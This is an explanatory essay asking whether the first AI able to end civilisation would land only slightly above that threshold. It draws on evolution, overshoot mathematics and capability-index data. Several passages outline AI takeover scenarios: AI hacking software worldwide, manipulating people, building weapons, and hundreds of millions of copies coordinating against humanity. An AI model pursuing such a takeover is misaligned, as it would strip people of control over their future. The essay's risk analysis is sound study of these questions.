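# Is the first dangerous level of AI close to the level that could end civilisation?

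## What does the argument say, and what does it leave open?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. In a 2025 Scientific American article, a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone, and described such a catastrophe as highly uncertain.

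Much of the writing on this risk concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Holden Karnofsky, Cold Takes, 2022) summarises the standard scenario, in which an AI researches how to build better AI, hacks into software across the world, manipulates people and develops weapons that can overpower human militaries. Another argument is that if capability is hard to produce, the first AI able to end civilisation should be only slightly more capable than it needs to be, so the catastrophe would happen before anyone built a superintelligence.

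A short essay written in August 2022 for Refine, a conceptual research incubator hosted by the AI safety company Conjecture, put the argument in roughly this form. About two months earlier, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made the same point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky often described AI systems that easily build nanotechnology, machinery on the scale of molecules, and use it to overpower humanity. Christiano thought this very unlikely. By the time any AI could do it, he wrote, other AI systems would either kill humans "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research and development.

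### The premises and the conclusion

Capability means what a system can get done, regardless of how it works internally. The existential level is the lowest capability at which an AI could cause an existential catastrophe, given the state of the world at the time. Overshoot is how far the first system to pass a threshold exceeds it.

Suppose, for example, that a fairground ride admits children who are at least 120 centimetres tall, and a girl's parents measure her on each birthday. She is 118 centimetres tall when she turns seven and 124 when she turns eight, so she overshoots the mark by 4 centimetres. Nobody would expect her to be 170 centimetres tall on the first birthday she is past the mark.

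The 2022 essay's argument rests on two premises. One is that the first system to pass the existential level is the one that acts, even if it only barely passes it. The other is that more capable systems are harder to produce, because they take more luck and stronger optimisation (a more intensive search for designs that work).

The argument then relies on the order in which AI systems arrive. Developers reach easier levels before harder ones, so a system that barely clears the existential level appears before one far above it. The first system ends civilisation, and nobody remains to build the second. Whatever kills humanity will therefore be only slightly above the threshold. The pattern comes from a remark about evolution by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in How We Get to Next's *Animals vs Robots*, that humans are "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological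 civilization".

The conclusion needs both premises. If greater capability were no harder to produce, developers might happen to build a vastly capable AI as readily as one barely able to end civilisation, and could overshoot that level by any amount. If barely capable systems existed without doing anything terrible, the system that finally ended civilisation might come much later and be much stronger.

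A reader who replied to Christiano's essay noticed this second possibility. The reader wrote that Yudkowsky's stories should be about the first AI powerful enough to attempt a takeover, but that they usually feature one far more intelligent than a takeover requires. The reader suggested either making the AI weaker or supposing that humans had already built safe systems at every level up to that of the stronger AI. The second change keeps the AI far more intelligent than it needs to be, but it also gives humanity many capable, friendly AIs.

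An AI system that could just barely end civilisation might also never get the opportunity, because people are reluctant to rely on unproven tools. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, discusses a comparable threshold on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the moment when AI systems could just barely carry on AI research without humans. She expects that moment to be hard to spot, because nobody would bother to hand research over to systems that might barely manage it.

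### The exceptions

The author of the 2022 essay did not present the second premise as certain, and named circumstances in which the overshoot would grow.

Capability might jump suddenly as effort increases. For some AI designs, a little more work could yield much more capability, and a developer who came upon one by chance would go from a system well below the existential level to one well above it. In the fairground example, this is equivalent to the girl growing half a metre between two birthdays.

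The essay's main example of such a jump was fast recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. If this were easy to set off, superintelligence could arrive early. Commenters on the essay added that a system that keeps improving after it passes the threshold may be far above it by the time it acts.

Easy gains are a milder exception. A young field has plenty of them left, and developers who compete for them take large steps. In the discussion that followed the essay, the author accepted that a threshold crossed in such a period would bring a larger overshoot than one crossed during slow, incremental progress, though still a modest one unless self-improvement took off.

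These exceptions weaken the argument considerably. The remaining claim is that if capability is rising in small steps when someone first passes the existential level, the first system past that level will be only slightly above it. This is nearly true by definition. The size of the steps is an empirical question, and the essay contains an intuition about it but no measurements.

### Three claims that people run together

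The "dangerous level" is the lowest capability at which an AI could cause, or substantially help cause, serious large-scale harm. The "gap" is the distance between that level and the existential level, in capability or in time.

With these terms it is possible to separate three claims that discussions of the subject often merge:

1. The overshoot is small: the first system past the existential level lands just above it.
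2. The existential level lies near human ability.
3. The gap is small: the first dangerous capabilities come shortly before the existential level.

They are independent of one another, which is easy to see on a number line. Capability runs from 0 to 400, with human ability (H) at 100. D is the dangerous level, E is the existential level, and S is the first system past E. A distance of 10 points or less counts as small. The units are arbitrary, and the single line is a simplification because real capability has many dimensions.

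```
          0         100       200       300       400
World 1   ------D---H-------------------ES---------
World 2   ----D-----HE---------S-------------------
World 3   ----------H------------------DE---------S
```

In World 1, only the claim about overshoot is true. The existential level is 300, and the first system to pass it reaches 310. That system is nonetheless far above human ability, and AI became dangerous at 60, which is 240 points below the existential level.

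In World 2, the existential level is 110, just above human ability. AI became dangerous at 40, which left a gap of 70 points. Developers then jumped from somewhere below 110 to 210, overshooting the existential level by 100 points.

In World 3, AI does no serious large-scale harm until it reaches 290, just below the existential level of 300. Both levels are far above human ability, and the first system to pass 300 reaches 400.

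The premises of the 2022 essay concern one distance on this line, S minus E. Capability is hard to produce, which is a reason to expect S to be low in the region above E, and the essay assumes that the first system acts, which makes S the system that matters. This reasoning is the same whether E is 110 or 300. It does not depend on where H is, so it cannot show that the existential level is near human ability. It does not depend on D either. The essay does describe a stock-market crash set off by simple trading algorithms, but if that counts as serious large-scale harm, D is low on the line and the gap between D and E is wider for any given E.

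The gap can be measured in years as well as in capability, and its length in years depends on how fast AI improves. The 70 points in World 2 take seven years if AI gains 10 points a year, and one year if it gains 70. Christiano expected weaker systems to precede stronger ones at every stage, which favours a small overshoot. He also saw no strong technological hurdles around human level and expected little time to pass between weak AI systems and very strong ones. Someone who shares his view can believe that the gap is wide in capability but short in years.

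### What "near human ability" could mean

Some people defend the second claim without assuming anything about how hard it is to produce capability. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that the danger does not depend on superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and estimates that its developer could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year with the computing power used to train it. He thinks that if those copies coordinated against humanity, they could win through their numbers and resources.

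*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay from early 2025, also places the existential level near human ability, but it uses a much more demanding standard for "human". The relevant skill is real-world strategy: predicting what people and groups will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years. Human level in this skill means the level of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, and superhuman agents are measured against the best groups of humans. The author expects existential risk no sooner than AI agents reach human level in this skill, and probably soon after. Such an agent could still be very bad at many other things. The author's example is that it need not be able to solve a Rubik's Cube with its own hands if it can pay or persuade someone who can.

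So the mark at 100 on the number line could stand for one competent remote worker or for a government at its best, and these are very far apart. It is also unclear whether the AI being measured is one copy or all the copies together. Each copy of Karnofsky's AI is close to human ability, but several hundred million copies working together can do far more than any individual. A person who says that "roughly human-level AI" could end civilisation may mean that a huge number of copies could do it, which is a modest claim about each copy, or that a small number could, which is a bold claim.

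The word "lowest" also matters in the definition of the existential level, which is the point where a takeover first becomes possible. That could be long before a takeover becomes easy. Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence describes a stage at which humans would be worse than useless for reaching any physical goal, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. She places this stage well past the point where AI is barely self-sufficient. She also warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the exact definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

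The level also changes over time. The 2022 essay notes that a system needs less intelligence to wreak havoc when people have already handed it control over resources, and that new destructive technologies could leave the world more fragile. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* reports a similar, half-joking point from Yudkowsky, whose "Moore's Law for Mad Science" holds that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The level can also rise. In the discussion under *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, one commenter suggested that humanity might stay ahead by continually raising its own strategic ability. The author agreed that this was possible in principle but doubted it, because AI systems could adopt many of the same improvements.

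If the existential level falls, AI could overshoot it by a large margin in a way that the 2022 essay's exceptions do not cover. Suppose the existential level is 150 and the best existing system is at 140. If a new technology then lowers the existential level to 110, the system is 30 points above it, even though nobody has improved the system.

### Where the argument directs attention

The 2022 essay suggests that concern about superintelligence may be premature, because less sophisticated systems might end civilisation long before anyone built a mind beyond human comprehension. On this view, researchers should worry more about systems slightly above human ability, or perhaps below it, and less about systems far above it. They would then shift some attention from how to control a mind that can outthink every human to what a system barely capable of ending civilisation would lack, such as money,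 machinery or human helpers, and who might supply it.

That redirection requires the second claim as well as the first. In World 1 the overshoot is only 10 points, but the first system able to end civilisation is still three times as high on the scale as humans. Someone there who prepared for slightly superhuman AI would be preparing for the wrong thing. When commenters asked how unintelligent a civilisation-ending AI could be, the author described themselves as fairly agnostic and replied that the argument works wherever the threshold lies. It does, but only as an argument about overshoot. The case for watching systems near human ability needs evidence about what ending civilisation would take.

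## Are humans about the least intelligent species that could build a civilisation?

Nick Bostrom's remark about the "stupidest possible biological species" comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the same sentence, which Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* reproduces, he calls technological civilisation "a niche we filled because we got there first" and sees no sign that humans are ideally suited to it.

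If Bostrom is right, humans are a real case in which the first species past a threshold landed just above it.

### Little time to overshoot

Human ancestors became more intelligent in small steps over millions of years, until they were intelligent enough to build a civilisation. Civilisation then followed quickly by the standards of evolution, so natural selection had little time to make humans more intelligent than civilisation required.

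The approximate dates are:

| Event | Years ago | Share of the time since the last common ancestor with chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees | 6,000,000 | 100% |
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 5% |
| First farming | 12,000 | 0.2% |
| Industrial revolution | 250 | 0.004% |

The last two rows fit Bostrom's account well. At 25 years per generation, about 470 generations separate the first farms from the first factories. Some populations evolved the ability to digest milk as adults during that time, but 470 generations is very few for a major change to the brain.

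The wait before farming is harder to explain. If civilisation needed only a certain level of individual intelligence, and the first *Homo sapiens* had reached it, humans should not have kept hunting and gathering for another 288,000 years.

Humans were probably intelligent enough to farm tens of thousands of years before anyone did. People began to farm independently in south-west Asia, China, New Guinea and the Americas, all within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Some of these populations had lived apart for tens of thousands of years, so it would be a strange coincidence if each had evolved past the same mental threshold at nearly the same time. More likely, they had all passed it before they separated. Humans 300,000 years ago may not yet have reached that threshold. Their skulls had room for a brain of modern size, but the braincase was longer and lower than it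 is today and became rounded only gradually, so the brain may still have been reorganising.

This delay is weaker evidence against Bostrom's claim than it first appears. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains. If the common ancestor had a chimpanzee-sized brain, and brains in the human line then grew at a constant percentage rate for 6 million years to 3.5 times that size, 300,000 years of growth would multiply brain size by 3.5^(0.3/6), an increase of 6 or 7 per cent. If all the growth took place in the last 2 million years, the increase would be about 20 per cent. So humans could have passed the threshold when their species appeared and still have been fairly close to it when they began to farm 288,000 years later. Brain size is a crude substitute for intelligence, but the calculation shows how little evolution can add in 300,000 years.

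### Culture instead of brainpower

A more serious objection is that a lack of individual intelligence may not have been what delayed civilisation. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to cumulative culture. People copy useful techniques, improve them slightly and pass them on, until their shared knowledge exceeds anything one person could invent. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived comfortably. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that was also a local food, but did not know how to prepare it safely.

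An experiment published in 2007 by Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues supports Henrich's view. They gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning from others. Human adults would have beaten the chimpanzees at everything, but they would have had decades of other people's knowledge to draw on, so the tests could not have separated the effect of their brains from that of their upbringing.

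On Henrich's account, when civilisation arises depends on population size, how well people communicate and whether the climate lets them settle. Larger populations produce more inventions and are less likely to lose old ones. Henrich's best-known evidence is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people later stopped making bone tools and other equipment, which Henrich attributed to a population too small to maintain difficult skills. Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed that reading in 2016, arguing that the archaeological record does not show that population size drives cultural complexity.

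Climate probably explains some of the timing. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was practically impossible during the last ice age, when the weather was dry and erratic and the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. That would explain why separate populations all began farming soon after it ended. But *Homo sapiens* had already lived through an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, and there is no trace of farming from that time, so something else must have been missing. We can't tell from the dates whether it was population, language or accumulated knowledge, as Henrich's account suggests, or a last increment of intelligence, as Bostrom's does.

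The two accounts disagree about what holds a civilisation back. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. But the first farmers and the builders of the first steam engines had practically the same brains. The engine builders could do far more because they had inherited more from earlier generations.

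If culture determined when civilisation began, "least intelligent" may be the wrong description of humans. They might have been intelligent enough long before then, but had too small a population or an unsuitable climate. A less intelligent species might also have built a civilisation if it had larger groups, longer lives or a stronger habit of copying. Nobody can check, because there has been only one civilisation, and the species most likely to have built another, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct. Bostrom's claim is therefore a conclusion from reasoning about thresholds, much like the claim about AI that people model on it. It illustrates that reasoning well but is not independent evidence for it.

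### Intelligent animals without a civilisation

Other animals can help us study intelligence separately from civilisation. In *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong asks which stages on the way to a civilisation are difficult. Chimpanzees and gorillas are little help, because they are closely related to humans and would be intelligent anyway. Animals that evolved intelligence independently are more useful.

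Dolphins are one such case. Their last common ancestor with humans was a small mammal that lived alongside the dinosaurs, and Armstrong assumes it was less intelligent than a modern octopus. Octopuses are another case. Their last common ancestor with humans was probably less than a centimetre long, with the simplest possible brain. Intelligence has therefore evolved from almost nothing to octopus level in one lineage, and from below octopus level to dolphin level in another. Armstrong concludes that dolphin-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once animals have a central nervous system.

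Armstrong's list of possible obstacles separates the step from dolphin to human intelligence from the step from human intelligence to technological civilisation, so an intelligent species could in principle never build a civilisation. He would place most of the difficulty earlier, before the first central nervous system. His readers suggested what an intelligent animal might lack. One pointed out that dolphins have no limbs for making complex tools, and another that octopuses die after mating, so they have no chance to teach their young.

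These examples suggest that civilisation requires several things besides intelligence. A species that meets every other requirement could start a civilisation with less intelligence than one that has to compensate for clumsy hands or short lives.

### Does evolution show that intelligence is hard to produce?

The 2022 essay also assumed that greater capability is harder to produce. The history of life seems to offer evidence on this, since human-like intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth and, as far as anyone knows, has appeared only once.

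That evidence is hard to interpret. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares a case in which most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one in which only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In both cases, the inhabitants of a successful planet would see that evolution had produced them, so they couldn't use that fact to work out which case they were in. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the result.

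Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to explain the two main theories of how to reason in such a position. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, and 1 per cent of people would be after tails. The probability of heads is therefore 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101.
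- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, and you end up at 50/50.

Self-indication multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by 10^1000, because there would then be that many more planets with observers like us. Hardly any biological evidence could outweigh that, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no facts. Under self-sampling, the existence of humans is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, so the evidence has to come from the details of evolutionary history.

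Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved memory and tool use separately, which is evidence against it being very hard to get from the first nervous systems to animals of that kind. But nervous systems themselves may have evolved by luck, and an octopus brain may be built in a way that could never produce human-level intelligence, however large it grew. No animal outside the human line has reached that level. This is ambiguous evidence that reaching it is hard, since the first species to do so may take over the niche and prevent others from following.

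### Hard steps

The timing of evolution is another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared rather late in the period when Earth can support life. Recent estimates put that period at about 5.5 billion years, of which about 4.5 billion have passed. Carter saw no reason for evolution to usually take about as long as a star's lifetime to produce intelligence, so he expected it to take either much less time or much more. If it usually took much less, humans should have appeared early. He concluded that it usually takes much more, and that Earth is one of the few planets where intelligence evolved before the planet became uninhabitable.

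His model assumes that the route to intelligence includes a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson explained their timing with an analogy. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about the attempts that succeed, and in one of those the three hardest locks might take 15, 17 and 19 minutes. A lock that takes 100 hours on average looks much like one that takes a single hour, because we never hear about the attempts in which it took too long.

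So we can't tell from the dates how hard each step was, but we can use them to estimate the number of steps. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the formula. If a planet is habitable for a time t and there are n hard steps, the last one happens on average at t × n/(n + 1). Humans arrived about 80 per cent of the way through Earth's habitable period, which implies four steps. Watson then allows for the long periods the planet needed to adjust after some steps, such as the time oxygen took to build up in the air. With 1.5 billion years of such delays, the best estimate falls to between two and three steps.

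Steps this rare should be very far apart in time. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one can have occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged, which rules out a long series of lucky breaks on the way from ape to human. Carter himself suspected that there was one, which he called "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps at all. They surveyed eight published lists of candidates, all of which included the origin of *Homo sapiens*. Such an event is usually considered improbable because it seems to have happened only once. But it may have happened several times with only one line surviving, or the first success may have prevented later ones. Other hominins, for example, may have been developing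 similar minds when *Homo sapiens* displaced them.

Mills and colleagues also have a different explanation for why humans appeared so late. People need air with at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and fires need about 88 per cent. Oxygen reliably reached such levels only around 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived during the first 91 per cent of Earth's history, however likely they were to evolve. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

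Oxygen levels explain why no technological species arose in Earth's first 4 billion years better than they explain why one took another 400 million years to appear. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years, so he still counts the origin of humans as an unlikely step. His argument is reasonable, but it does not show that a lack of intelligence was the obstacle. Technological species could also be rare because few animals combine hands, long childhoods and large social groups.

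Settling the hard-steps debate would only partly address the 2022 essay's premise, which is about every further gain in capability. The debate is about how unlikely evolution was to reach human-level intelligence. A species might need extraordinary luck to reach that level and then find further progress easy. No species has gone beyond human level, so evolution has left no evidence about what lies above it.

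### Chimpanzees and humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the most recent part of this history to argue that small changes can have very large effects. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that chimpanzee and human brains have the same main parts. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but no special module for engineering. The main visible difference is size. Brains in the human line became larger and better in small steps, until humans could travel to the moon.

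They call this a threshold effect and compare it to nuclear fission. In a lump of uranium, neutrons set off reactions that release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly fewer than one new neutron on average, and runs away if it leads to slightly more. Adding a little uranium can raise the average above one without changing anything about the individual neutrons.

The comparison is more persuasive about results than about intelligence. Early *Homo sapiens* also had large brains, but for most of its history the species could not have reached the moon. On Henrich's account, the quantity that has to exceed one in the fission analogy is naturally read as the rate at which a population gains knowledge divided by the rate at which it loses it. A slightly better brain could push a population past that point, but so could a larger group or a better language. Yudkowsky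 and Soares allow for this, since they do not claim to know which change mattered and suggest that it may have been communication, abstract thought or a combination of many things. They also note that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start.

Humans may be only slightly more intelligent than the least intelligent species that could start a civilisation, but they are vastly more capable than any species that could not, because passing the threshold allowed knowledge to accumulate. A small overshoot in brain design therefore led to an enormous gain in capability. An AI that barely passed a comparable threshold might likewise be modest in design and soon become far more capable than its immediate predecessors.

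### From evolution to engineering

Bostrom's point about the order in which levels of intelligence arrive is the part of his reasoning that applies most directly to AI. Levels that are easier to reach tend to come first, in engineering as in evolution, and whoever reaches them can change conditions for everyone who comes later.

The slow pace of evolution is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer intelligence. Developers can select for capability directly, whereas natural selection has no aim and favours intelligence only when it improves survival and reproduction overall. A larger brain needs more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Much of natural selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against parasites that keep evolving.

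Shulman and Bostrom calculated that simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10^16. Avoiding evolution's inefficiencies would reduce the requirement, but they could not say whether by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25. That uncertainty is too large to base a forecast for AI on the history of life.

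Developers can also choose how far to go at each step, whereas natural selection works with small variations on the parents. Developers can copy one another's methods within months and combine ideas from separate projects, while species such as octopuses and crows could not share their adaptations. This sharing makes it less likely that one AI system would be alone above a threshold for long, as humans have been.

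Bostrom's argument works for humans because civilisation developed much faster than brains did. Human brains have had almost no time to improve in the 12,000 years since the first farms. The most important difference is that AI systems change much faster than brains. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 four years later was 1.8 trillion. That is more than a thousandfold increase, while the human brain grew three- or fourfold over millions of years. Size is no better a measure of capability in AI than in animals, but at that pace even a delay of a few years between passing a threshold and acting on it could allow a large overshoot.

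## How far past a threshold does the first system to cross it land?

The 2022 essay's premise that capability is hard to produce does not guarantee a small overshoot. Even if each level is harder to reach than the one below it, the overshoot can still be enormous. Its size depends on how steeply the difficulty rises and how big a step developers take with each attempt.

### If designs were random draws

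Suppose developers produce AI designs more or less by luck, and keep going until one passes a threshold T. Let P(x) be the share of designs with a capability above x. This share falls as x rises, which is an exact way to state that higher levels are harder to produce. The average overshoot is then:

average overshoot = (area under P from T upwards) ÷ P(T)

Three common curves give very different answers:

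- **Exponential:** P(x) = e^(−λx), so the share of designs falls by the same factor with every extra point. The average overshoot is 1/λ, wherever the threshold lies.
- **Pareto:** P(x) is proportional to 1/x^α. Of the designs above T, a share of (T/(T + y))^α exceed it by more than y. Adding this up over every y gives an average overshoot of T/(α − 1), provided α is above 1. The overshoot grows in proportion to the threshold.
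- **Normal:** This is the bell curve, on which high values become rare faster and faster. If T is three standard deviations above the mean, the average overshoot is about 0.28 standard deviations.

The table compares examples of these curves in which a threshold of 300 is equally hard to pass.

| Distribution of designs | Designs above 300 | Designs above 400 | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
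| Normal (mean 150, standard deviation 50) | 1 in 740 | 1 in 3.5 million | 14 |
| Exponential (mean 45.4) | 1 in 740 | 1 in 6,700 | 45 |
| Pareto (α = 2) | 1 in 740 | 1 in 1,300 | 300 |

The essay's premise is true in every row, since 400 is harder to reach than 300. Yet in the Pareto case, the first design past 300 lands at 600 on average. A few very large successes pull that average up, but even the median overshoot is 124 points.

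So the argument needs the share of successful designs to fall by a large factor within a distance that counts as small, which is a stronger premise than "higher is harder". Nobody knows whether this is true of AI designs. Extreme values become rare much faster among people's heights, which roughly follow a normal curve, than among the largest fortunes, which roughly follow a Pareto curve. The essay contains no reason to think that AI designs are more like heights than fortunes.

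### If progress comes in steps

Developers usually improve on the best methods they have rather than drawing designs at random, so it is more realistic to treat progress as a series of steps that each raise the record by some amount.

If every step is the same size, a randomly placed threshold will on average lie halfway up a step. If the girl at the fairground kept growing 6 centimetres a year, she would overshoot a randomly placed mark by 3 centimetres on average.

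With unequal steps, the threshold is more likely to fall within a large step than a small one. If the steps are s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up to S, the chance that it falls within step s₁ is s₁/S. The average overshoot in that case is s₁/2. Multiplying these two numbers for each step and adding the results gives:

average overshoot = (s₁² + s₂² + …) ÷ 2(s₁ + s₂ + …)

For steps of 1, 1 and 8 points, the average overshoot is 66/20, or 3.3 points, while half the average step is only 1.7. The 8-point step contributes most to this average overshoot because it covers most of the scale. A field that usually advances in small steps can therefore still have a large average overshoot if it occasionally jumps.

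### The steps since GPT-4

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes scores we can use to try this formula on real systems. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many tests into a single number. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

In Epoch's September 2026 table, the record rises in 17 steps from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, counting models released on the same day as one step. The steps add up to 36.3 points and their squares to 129.9. Epoch does not publish an average overshoot, but the formula gives 129.9/(2 × 36.3), or about 1.8 points.

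That is almost exactly the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released on the same day. Counting same-day models separately gives 22 steps averaging 1.6 points. An earlier edition of the table, with GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, also gives 22 steps averaging about 1.6 points, and the largest step is 6.1 points.

The overshoot is also small when measured in time. Epoch AI measured a pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, and about 15 in an analysis that started from April 2024. At those rates, developers take five to seven weeks to gain 1.6 to 1.8 points.

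Two steps were much larger than average. OpenAI's o1-mini raised the record by 6.6 points in September 2024, and o1 raised it by another 6.0 that December. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The two steps make up 35 per cent of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. If a threshold had been placed at random between those two models' scores, there would have been about a 19 per cent chance that the first system to cross it landed more than 3 points above it.

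Competition between developers keeps the steps between records small. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reports that the lead on the index changed 17 times after February 2024 and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record by 0.8 points, because OpenAI already had a model nearly as good. But it scored 4.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. If Anthropic had been the only company at the frontier, the step would have been six times as large.

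More recent steps look similar. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166 and its closest rival, Claude Fable 5.1, a score of 164. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are level on the index. If two companies' models are that close, both may pass a threshold at almost the same time.

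### How much can the index show?

The scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than all but one of the steps in the table. Some of the smallest steps may not be real improvements.

The table also covers only released models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. The first system past a dangerous threshold could likewise exist inside a company for months before anyone outside knew of it. Companies also build intermediate versions they never release, so the real steps may be smaller than the public ones.

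Most importantly, the index does not measure danger, and it does not measure even ordinary usefulness very well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led the index. A two-point gain might add little to a system's ability to cause a catastrophe, or it might include the one ability the system had lacked.

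The calculation does show that the frontier has usually moved in small steps since 2023 on a broad measure of test performance. If the existential level is a point on such a scale, and progress continues in the same way, the 2022 essay's conclusion is about right.

### Developers can choose large steps

A commenter on the 2022 essay doubted that progress would come in small steps, because AI developers often use several times as much computing power as in their previous attempt. The commenter's example was OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. Nobody had trained a model 90 per cent as big before it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and the largest comparable model until then, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion.

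The reason is partly financial. A model 1 per cent larger than the last would cost about as much to train and do almost nothing new, so the commenter thought it more sensible to double the size each time. If each system uses twice the computing power of the last, and the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between two systems on a logarithmic scale, the first system to cross it will use on average 1.4 times the computing power needed to reach it. With tenfold increases, the average is 3.9 times.

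The essay's author replied that easy gains would enlarge the overshoot but still leave it modest. That is reasonable, because ten times the computing power does not make a system ten times as capable. But neither person had measured how much capability a jump in size adds.

Epoch's table leaves out models from before 2023, so the calculation above does not include the step up to GPT-4. The table's score of 113 for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo allows a rough estimate of that step. If the record before GPT-4 was about that high, GPT-4 raised it by 13 points, twice as much as any model since. Including this step would raise the average overshoot from 1.8 points to about 3.1. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 then led the index for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months.

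The commenter was right that developers sometimes take large steps, and one large step can change the average considerably. Still, an overshoot of 3 points is only about eleven weeks of progress at the recent pace.

### Jumps in other technologies

Three years of scores are too few to show how large the rare jumps can be. *Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020) looked for such jumps in dozens of technological trends over a much longer period, and measured each by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. Ten events each advanced at least one measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier trend.

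Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. The strongest chemical explosives are less than twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, which made it roughly 3,400 times as powerful as TNT by weight. If the threshold had been 10 times the power of TNT, the first bomb to cross it would have overshot by a factor of about 340. Nuclear weapons were extremely hard to produce, but that did not limit the overshoot, because no weaker weapon of the same kind came first.

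Another of the ten events required no new physics. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was several times the size of any earlier ship, and nobody built one of greater tonnage for more than 40 years. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, simply decided to build a far larger ship. The *Great Eastern* was very hard to launch and lost its owners a lot of money.

These cases show that large jumps happen, but not how often. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its list isn't a fair sample of technology. The group also counted a jump in any measure it found interesting. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was far ahead in size but not in speed.

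By this standard, the steps in Epoch's index are small. Before reasoning models, the record rose by about 6 points a year, so the 6.6 points that o1-mini added in 12 weeks equalled about 13 months of earlier progress. This was the largest step since GPT-4 and came from a new method of training AI, but it was far smaller than a century of progress. Automated AI research could produce larger steps, but that would be a break from the pattern of recent years.

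### A small step on one scale can be a large step on another

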